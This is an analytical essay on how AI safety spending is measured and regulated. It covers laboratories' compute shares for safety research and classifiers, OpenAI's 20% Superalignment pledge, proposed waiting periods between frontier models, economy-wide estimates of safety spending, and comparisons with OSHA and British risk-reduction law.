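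No other laboratory seems to publish a comparable figure. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how much its researchers use AI agents, how much code they write and how many experiments they run. OpenAI's 20% overhead covers only the work it monitors, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Coverage of Anthropic's share prospectus, from October 2026, gives total spending on compute but no newer figure for safety.

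### When better safety work lowers the share

Anthropic warns that compute measures spending, not effort. If its engineers make a classifier more efficient, safety's share of compute falls, even though the classifier blocks as many dangerous requests as before.

This effect can be large. If Anthropic counted its classifiers as safety compute, on top of the $1.4bn for research, the 2025 version, with its 23.7% overhead, would bring the total to $5.2bn, or about 12% of all compute. The 2026 version, with an overhead of about 1%, would bring the total to $1.6bn, or 4%, so safety's share would fall by two-thirds.

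A laboratory can also add protection without using much more compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges each conversation for signs of misuse right after it answers. Like a probe, this check reuses processing already done for the conversation, so Claude only has to read a short instruction and write a few words. If the conversation were 10,000 tokens long and the instruction and verdict came to 100, Claude would process about 1% as many new tokens as a separate classifier that had to read the whole conversation.

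In tests on Claude Fable 5, this check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. This improvement would hardly show in safety's share of compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a classifier that used 4% of a laboratory's compute could do the same job a year later with about 0.3%. But the laboratory would probably need a better classifier by then, because attackers would have better models too.

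A required minimum share would therefore be useful because a firm that reduced the compute its classifiers use would have to put some of the savings into other safety work to stay above the minimum. The drawback is that a firm with no other worthwhile safety work to do would have little reason to make its classifiers more efficient.

As with the filter for training data, safety's share also depends on whether the laboratory counts chip-hours or operations. According to Epoch AI, research experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety experiments got half as many operations out of each chip-hour as the laboratory's other work, 6% of chip-hours would be about 3% of operations.

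Safety's share of compute also doesn't measure how many people work on safety. A researcher who works mainly with pencil and paper uses almost no compute, while one who tests large models uses a great deal. If a laboratory moved half its safety staff from testing large models to pencil-and-paper work, safety's share of its compute would fall sharply even though nobody had left.

### One allocation, several safety shares

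Anthropic published shares of its R&D compute, but the same safety work can be set against other totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that laboratories regularly publish how they use all their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such disclosures, with outside auditors to check them. Dean and Larsen illustrate theirs with an invented laboratory:

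| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the traffic reused for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen define capability R&D broadly, as any research that improves models' abilities, even if it also helps safety. "Other R&D" is research that improves those abilities little or not at all. If all other R&D is safety work, safety gets 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to R&D, or 5.9%, which is almost the same as Anthropic's 6%.

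EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving some of its compute for safety. Suppose a law or an agreement between laboratories set the minimum at 5%. Whether the invented laboratory complied would depend on the wording:

| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share | 5% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | R&D compute | 5.9% | Met |
| Other R&D | All compute | 4.0% | Missed |
| Other R&D | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | Missed |
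| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% | Met |
| Half of other R&D | R&D compute | 2.9% | Missed |

The last row allows for some of the other R&D to be unrelated to safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a related definition that also excludes narrow product development from capability research. Redesigning a chatbot's menus, for example, makes the model neither more capable nor safer.

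Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to limit how fast AI improves. But if the same rule were applied to a minimum on safety work, a laboratory would get no credit for a project that helped both safety and capability. A firm close to the minimum might then drop such a project for a less useful one that was purely about safety.

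If classifiers didn't count, the invented laboratory would have to increase its other R&D by a quarter, from 4% to 5% of all compute, to meet a 5% minimum. For a firm with Anthropic's compute bill, that extra percentage point would cost about $400m a year.

Counting classifiers toward the minimum makes it easier to meet, but less efficient classifiers then count for more. In Dean and Larsen's example, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system. If the laboratory switched to classifiers with a 1% overhead and used the spare chips to serve more customers, its classifiers would use about 0.2% of all its compute. Its total safety share would fall from 8% to 4.2%, and it would miss the minimum because its classifiers had become more efficient.

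The choice of denominator matters even more if laboratories slow down. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) also show how a laboratory divides its compute after moving some away from capability research. Capability R&D falls from 64% to 19% of compute, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and classifiers and other R&D each rise from 4% to 11%.

Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 5.9% to 37%, but much of that comes from the cut in capability research. If the laboratory had made the same cut and kept safety research at 4% of all compute, safety's share of R&D would have risen to 17% with no additional safety experiments. The classifiers' share also grows, but only because there is more traffic to check. They use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers in both allocations, so their larger share doesn't reflect more careful checking of each request.

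A laboratory can more easily meet a minimum safety share of R&D compute if it slows its capability research. A regulator may want that, since safety researchers would have more time to catch up. But if the regulator wants more safety research done, it also needs to know how much compute that research uses, in chip-hours or operations.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, would lead it. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort."

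Because OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "to date", the total was fixed in July 2023 and would not grow with the company's later compute. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread that fifth over the four years. Fortune (2024) reports, citing one source familiar with the team's work, that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% in the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

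To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and that its capacity then tripled each year. Suppose also that it used all of this capacity, and that "secured" meant chips already in use, not chips on order. A fixed 20 units a year then becomes a smaller share of the total each year:

Share in year n = 20% ÷ 3^(n−1)

| Year of the promise | OpenAI's compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year |
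|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

If OpenAI delivered one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, the team would still get 0.5% of the four-year total, and its share in the fourth year would be only 0.6%. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have come to 800 units over the four years, ten times the total from 20 units a year and 40 times the total from five units a year.

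Tripling is a reasonable guess. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Twenty units a year would be 3.2% of the four-year total if OpenAI's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and 0.9% if it grew fourfold.

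A promise of this kind is worth most at the start, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept it then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised compute and got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. OpenAI had dissolved the team by May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period.

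If the promise meant 20% in the first year, a team with 1–2% got at most a tenth of what it was promised. If it meant 5%, the team got at most two-fifths. But if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, 1–2% was on schedule. The promise was worded so loosely that the first year's figures alone couldn't prove OpenAI had broken it, though OpenAI dissolved the team before the fourth year.

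OpenAI later said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. Counting all of that work towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. Suppose a laboratory used 3.6% of its compute for safety research each year, as Anthropic may do now. If its compute grew as shown in the table, it would use 144 units on safety over the four years, well above the 80 required under the most generous reading of a fixed promise. But it would use only 3.6 units in the first year, and its running total would not pass the promised amount until the fourth.

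A fixed amount of compute can do more work as AI gets cheaper. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, 20 units in the second year would get as much work from a model of a given standard as 260 units in the first. For some safety research, such as having AI systems search old transcripts for signs of deception, this could more than make up for the shrinking share. But researchers who need to train and test the newest models need more compute as those models grow, so a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 would soon be too few for them.

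## A waiting period between models: one firm, an industry, an economy

A safety measure can also slow a laboratory down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026), and a government agency could lengthen it.

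AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a hidden fault in one model could affect its successors before anyone found it. Anthropic warns investors of this risk in its share-sale prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A waiting period between models would give testers time to look for such faults. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, as an experiment.

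The cost depends heavily on three choices that annawang (2026) lists in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks and when the clock starts. Amodei's version blocks only the use of the new model to improve future models. The firm can still sell the model to customers, so it loses far less than it would from a delayed launch. The wait also costs less if the clock starts when the firm files an early version of the model with an auditor, because part of the wait then passes while training continues.

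### How much later the next model arrives

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous one. If the new model would make research faster by some multiple, then:

Delay to the next model = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days, and if it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. The same rule therefore slows progress more as models get better at research.

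The delays add up over several models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate when AI would far surpass people. A 60-day wait delayed that date by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The simple formula gives a similar result for the 60-day wait if six models follow one another and each makes research about 1.5 times as fast as the last, because six delays of 21 days add up to 126 days.

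Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to add 3.5 to 5 months to the time before AI could do nearly all office work. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two", but by Lifland's estimate his proposed wait would gain less than half a year unless the agency lengthened it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version so inadequate that it barely counts as slowing down.

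### What one firm loses

A firm that waits sells its better model later, and it may lose customers to rivals that didn't wait. Suppose the successor to the invented model with $1bn in annual sales would bring in $1.5bn a year. Because the old model keeps selling, each day of delay costs the firm the difference in sales, about $1.4m, rather than the successor's full $4.1m. A 12-day delay costs about $16m.

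If rivals release their next models sooner, and customers who supply 5% of the old model's sales leave for a year, that costs the firm another $50m.

| Cost to the firm that waits | No rival waits | Rivals with four-fifths of the market wait | Every rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sales of the successor | $16m | $16m | $16m |
| Customers lost to rivals | $50m | $10m | $0 |
| Total | $66m | $26m | $16m |
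| Share of the old model's sales | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Applying the rule to every firm removes three-quarters of the firm's cost, much as it does for watermarks. The middle column is based on the assumption that customers leave in proportion to the market share of the rivals that don't wait. If most customers want the best model, a single rival that doesn't wait could take nearly all of the $50m.

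A shared wait costs each firm less than waiting alone, but it costs the economy more. When one firm waits alone, its rivals gain the $50m it loses to them, so the firms together lose only $16m. If five such firms all wait, each loses $16m and together they lose about $80m. Their customers also get better models later and can't get them elsewhere in the meantime.

A general rule can also change who leads. If it covers only the industry's most capable models, the leader waits while the others catch up, whereas if it covers every model above a fixed level of ability, all the firms lose roughly the same amount of time. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only its own research, so if Anthropic sold the new model during those two weeks, a rival could use it for AI research first, unless the terms of sale forbade it.

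### Counting days against a lead

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

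By contrast, Lifland estimates that the same six weeks delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continued while the training run was on hold. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted the time for security work, but its commercial cost is a poor guide to how much it slowed AI down.

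Foreign laboratories are the hardest rivals to include. In the AI Futures Project's example, a rival would need about a year to catch up with the leading American laboratory. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use 29% to 42% of that lead. If the actual lead were only three months, the delay would be longer than the lead.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to slow China down. Both can be right, because a wait of 60 to 90 days may fit within the lead even though several years would not.

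### What Anthropic tells investors about acting alone

Anthropic has become more cautious about promises that bind only itself. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said such commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In June the company said a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers around the world agreed to it and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

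Anthropic takes a similar position in its October prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too. The company also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't "close the loop", meaning use its models to build better ones. A waiting period restricts that activity, so investors could reasonably see a long one as a threat to the whole business rather than as a cost of 1.6% of sales.

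Anthropic announced its 14-day wait five weeks after filing the prospectus. The wait and the prospectus are compatible if the company considers 14 days short enough to bear alone. With a speed-up of 1.25, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than three days.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which by law must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty lets the directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

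### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

Critics suspect that the laboratories want rules because rules would help them. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks had already urged the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had argued for product liability instead of a system of official approvals.

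Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it is foolish to claim that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking for a slowdown is currently in the lead.

Karpf's point is strongest against a rule that delays every firm equally, since the leader would stay ahead. But the leader would also give up the chance to extend its lead, and its lead would shrink under a rule that covered only the most capable models. Who benefits therefore depends on which models the law covers, and a legislature can decide that without letting the firms write the law.

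Liability alone gives a firm too little reason to prevent the very largest accidents, because a firm can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that a badly behaved group of AI agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic has about $131bn in cash, by Mowshowitz's count.

Firms that agree to wait together may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety.

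The plaintiffs belong to the group that would bear much of the burden of a shared wait. In the invented example, each firm saves $50m when its rivals wait too, but every firm's subscribers get their better model 12 days late. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That benefits the firms, and it is the sort of thing competition lawyers worry about. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. A wait required by law would largely avoid the problem, because firms can obey a statute without making an agreement with each other.

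### How much a country might pay

Adding up the costs to firms doesn't show how much a whole country should be willing to spend on making AI safer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate that amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

Jones starts with the value that American policymakers put on preventing a death, around $10m. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's national income per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. National income is $30 trillion for about 340 million people, or roughly $88,000 each, so $5,000 is 5.7% of income per head. Jones rounds this to 5% and adds that the right amount depends on how well the spending works.

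That condition matters because the $5,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Removing half of it would be worth $2,500 per person a year, or 2.8% of income, and removing a fifth would be worth about 1.1%. A country should pay no more than these amounts for the whole programme, and the best amount may be lower, since the first billion dollars of safety work probably achieves more than the last.

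Covid-19 offers a check against actual behavior. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of national income, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about 13% of one year's income, or 0.7% a year over 20 years. That is still a large sum, but far below the 5% from the value-of-life calculation. The comparison also has a baseline problem, because many people would have stayed at home without any government order, so only part of the 4% loss was the result of a national decision.

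Jones then models how people weigh their own consumption against the chance of survival. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified, even with no value placed on future generations. His results vary widely. The investment newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario* reports that one calculation gives about four times the US defence budget. Halving the assumed risk gives 8.3% of national income. Assuming instead that safety measures remove 20% of the risk, rather than half, gives 5.9%. Counting the welfare of future generations raises the figure to 29.5%.

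Few voters would accept 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on future generations in this way, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Even the lowest of these shares is far larger than a laboratory's budget. One per cent of US national income is about $300bn a year; *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts it at $290bn.

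| Compared with | Amount a year | $300bn is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, third-quarter 2026 pace | $40bn | 7.5 times as much |
| OpenAI's planned compute spending, 2026 | $50bn | 6 times as much |
| Anthropic's revenue, third-quarter 2026 pace | $68bn | 4.4 times as much |
| Anthropic's estimated compute for safety research | $1.4bn | About 210 times as much |
| US population, 340 million | – | About $880 per person |

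No laboratory could pay that much, so it would be a mistake to read Jones's 1% as a target for a firm. A laboratory would not meet it by spending 1% of its own revenue on safety. For Anthropic, that would be $680m a year, less than half of what it probably already spends on compute for safety research.

It is also unclear whether anyone could spend $300bn a year well. Safety research needs experienced people as well as chips, and there are not 200 times as many of them available to hire. Governments could spend some of the money on related work, such as protecting computer networks or preparing for epidemics. Preparing for epidemics would address one of the dangers Jones considers, that somebody will use a future model to design a lethal virus. A waiting period for AI research would do little about a model already on sale.

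### Taking the compute from customers or from research

While Jones asks how much a country should spend, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a laboratory should find the extra compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At this "full speed", the laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts.

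Extra compute for safety has to come from either serving customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now without delaying better models, while taking it from capability research delays improvements but preserves current service. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs the period in which a dangerous model might do harm. A waiting period resembles the second choice because it slows research without reducing customers' compute.

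Gan compares the two by the services customers lose, and sets a limit called the service budget. In the main version, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the laboratory uses the budget at a constant rate, it can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% by cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. Gan assumes that customers give up the least valuable uses first, so they lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of its value.

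The same loss is 11.5% of the services customers would receive over 18 months but 0.37% of those they would receive over five years, because the laboratory's compute keeps growing. A rule that allowed customers to lose "11.5%" without naming the period could permit a loss 31 times as large if the period were read as five years.

Whether it is cheaper to take safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on whether research's chips can serve customers once the race ends. If they all can, the customers' share rises from 45% to 95%. Delaying that rise is expensive, so it is cheaper to take the safety compute from customers. If the chips can't serve customers, a delay costs much less, and some of the safety compute should come from research. The two sources cost the same when the customers' share after the race is 63.5%.

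The threshold depends on how much of its compute the laboratory initially spends on capability research. If that share is above about 64%, capability research becomes the cheaper source even when every chip can later serve customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, which would put it above that level.

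At the main service budget, Gan finds that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the laboratory takes the compute from customers and does more of the safety work early. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan calculates the probability P from the danger added up over the whole period, H:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A fall from 75% to 51% cuts H from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% cuts it from 0.29 to 0.15. So the measure removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases, even though the first drop is 24 percentage points and the second is 11.

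Gan stresses that none of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research to match another judgement, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieves less than that, the risk would fall by less. The model also has one laboratory and no prices, so it can't show what a firm would lose to rivals or what the lost services are worth in dollars.

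### Objections to counting for the whole economy

The risk is the least certain number in any such calculation. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no record to estimate from, and the figures are judgements that differ enormously. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, while Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". If the risk is 0.01%, removing it is worth $50 per person a year, or 0.06% of national income. If it is 10%, Jones's first calculation gives $1m per person, more than 11 years' income, which nobody could pay. The $10m value of a life comes from choices about small risks, and it stops making sense for large ones. Jones admitted that the question first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics, DT Next reports.

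The value of a whole population is so large that almost any delay passes the test. Suppose a waiting period held up benefits worth $600bn a year by four months, at a cost of $200bn. At $10m each, 340 million lives are worth $3,400 trillion. The wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing them all by 0.006 percentage points. No one can measure a change in risk that small, so we can't use this calculation to judge whether a wait is useful.

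People may also die because of the delay. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About three million Americans die each year. If future AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths, or 0.03% of the population. The delay would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.03 percentage points to save as many people, five times the reduction calculated from money alone. This probably overstates the loss, since Amodei's proposal would let medical researchers use each new model immediately and would delay only its successors.

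The delay could help or hurt workers. A nurse whose pay would rise with better AI loses four months of higher wages, while a translator whose job it would replace gains four months to find another. National income adds these effects together, so a delay can lower it while leaving many people better off.

Even if 1% of national income is the right amount, no one has a budget for the whole economy from which to pay it. The laboratories can't afford it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic accident might exceed the capacity of any one insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, so insurance premiums won't supply the money either. That leaves taxpayers, and Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. American taxpayers would also be paying to protect the other 96% of the world's people, and most of those people's governments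 would willingly let them.

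## How workplace, industrial and health rules choose the unit

Regulators had to choose units for safety costs long before anyone proposed a waiting period for AI models. Under American workplace law, the regulator compares the cost of a rule with what an industry can bear. British safety inspectors compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes. Officials who choose drugs for the English health service look at the cost of each extra year of healthy life, and then at the total bill.

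### American workplaces: what an industry can bear

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the regulator, OSHA, to set limits on toxic substances that protect employees "to the extent feasible". The Act doesn't say what "feasible" means, so the courts had to define it.

OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of workplace air in 1975, and later halved it to 50. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule in *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), according to the digest in Environmental Law Reporter. The court held that OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry. A rule can pass even if it will "portend disaster for some marginal firms". The judges applied the test one industry at a time, and accepted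 OSHA's case for smelters and battery makers but told it to reconsider many smaller industries.

A year later the cotton industry argued that OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. Cotton dust causes a lung disease whose worst form is called brown lung. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), 126,000 to 200,000 workers were exposed every day, and at least 35,000 current and retired workers had brown lung. The industry said new equipment would cost $2.5bn, while OSHA's estimate was closer to $500m, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling*. The industry's figure works out to $12,500 to $20,000 per exposed worker, and OSHA's to $2,500 to $4,000.

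The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The majority read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and concluded that the Act doesn't call for a comparison of costs and benefits. In its view, Congress had already made that comparison by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it is achievable. Before regulating a substance, OSHA must still show that it poses a significant risk, a condition that *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1983) traces to the Court's 1980 benzene decision.

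The industry is a sensible unit because a cost that falls on every competitor is easier to pass on to customers, as with watermarks. Judging affordability by industry also stops a careless employer from blocking a rule. In a 1974 asbestos case, the appeals court accepted that an employer who had lagged behind the rest of the industry might go out of business.

OSHA screens for industries that may be in trouble by checking whether a rule's yearly cost exceeds 1% of revenue or 10% of profits. The two thresholds are equal for an industry with a 10% profit margin. At a 4% margin, the profit test is stricter, because a cost of only 0.4% of revenue equals a tenth of profits. Exceeding either threshold leads to further analysis, and OSHA can still find the rule feasible.

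OSHA's 2016 silica rule, for example, covers dust from cutting stone, brick and concrete. The agency estimated that the proposed version would cost construction firms $511.2m a year and other industries $146.7m, and that the final version would cost about $1bn. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* counts more than 650,000 affected businesses and public bodies, about 89% of them with fewer than 20 employees. The average cost of the final rule was therefore roughly $1,500 each.

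For small firms, OSHA lowers the profit threshold to 5%. American Action Forum reports that small firms' costs exceeded 1% of revenue in one industry and 5% of profits in 15. OSHA therefore couldn't certify that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses. It had to publish a fuller analysis, but it didn't have to drop the rule. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the appeals court that had also decided the lead case, noted that more than two million American workers were exposed to silica and rejected the industry's challenges. OSHA varied the deadlines by industry. Construction firms had until June 2017 and most other employers until June 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and fracking companies got longer to install dust controls.

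The main weakness of the industry test is that it can give people in equal danger unequal protection. A rich industry may have to spend heavily to remove a modest risk, while workers in a poor one remain exposed because their employers can't pay. Defenders reply that the significant-risk requirement rules out trivial benefits and that Congress deliberately put health first. Their reply answers the complaint about wasteful spending but still leaves workers in poor industries with less protection.

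### British safety law: cost against the risk removed

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed. By the usual account, the Coal Board pointed to the cost of propping up every road in its mines, and lost because the question was whether it should have secured the one that collapsed.

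The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most British safety law, concludes that the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion must be before a firm may refuse.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, removing the risk is worth:

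Expected harm = value of all deaths and injuries × yearly chance × years = £9,283

HSE thinks the cost could reach about ten times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate, so the firm might have to spend up to £93,000. The courts have never fixed a multiple. Nuclear inspectors start from an HSE submission to a 1987 inquiry, which suggested multiples of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones.

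The calculation leaves out the plant's revenue and profit. HSE's 2001 policy statement, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, excludes a firm's ability to pay so that all firms face a "level playing field". The nuclear regulator, ONR, explains in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (as low as reasonably practicable) that it holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size. It does accept that a shortage of resources can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves.

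Lost income counts as a cost only if the firm loses it rather than receiving it later. When safety work interrupts an oil platform, the oil is still in the field afterwards, so HSE lets the operator count interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the full value of the oil. Delaying an AI model postpones some income and may lose some, because some customers will wait but the model may be out of date sooner after release.

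### Grouping and splitting measures

ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), the rail regulator's guidance to its inspectors, says that if a precaution is proportionate for one piece of equipment, the company should install it, even if it owns many similar pieces. This rules out comparing the cost of installing a precaution everywhere with the harm it would prevent in one place, a comparison that could make almost any precaution look unaffordable.

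Averages can mislead too. Suppose a railway has 1,000 crossings and each barrier costs £10,000. A barrier would prevent harm worth £20,000 at each of the 100 most dangerous crossings and £300 at each of the others.

| Barriers at | Cost | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 crossings | £10m | £2.27m | 4.4 |
| The 100 most dangerous | £1m | £2m | 0.5 |
| The other 900 | £9m | £0.27m | 33 |

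If the limit is three, the full programme fails the test, although 100 of the barriers are worth twice what they cost. HSE tells its inspectors to check for this. Firms should assess risk across the whole system, but when a measure is too expensive to apply everywhere, they should consider it location by location. ONR similarly expects operators to consider partial measures and combinations.

The baseline matters when a firm chooses between measures. Suppose a hazard's expected harm is worth £1m. An alarm costs £0.5m and prevents 80% of that harm, while full containment costs £3m and prevents 95%. Compared with having neither, containment costs 3.2 times the harm it prevents. As an upgrade from the alarm, it costs an extra £2.5m to prevent another £0.15m of harm, or 17 times as much. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous plants, requires firms to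 judge every option against the same baseline. It also forbids inspectors to accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. If the limit were five times the harm prevented, the firm would therefore have to install containment.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation lets neighbouring nuclear sites make a joint case about shared costs only if they belong to the same legal entity, so the company is the widest unit for counting costs. The government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) proposes a broader unit for part of the industry, with one public body managing risk across all civil decommissioning work instead of programme by programme.

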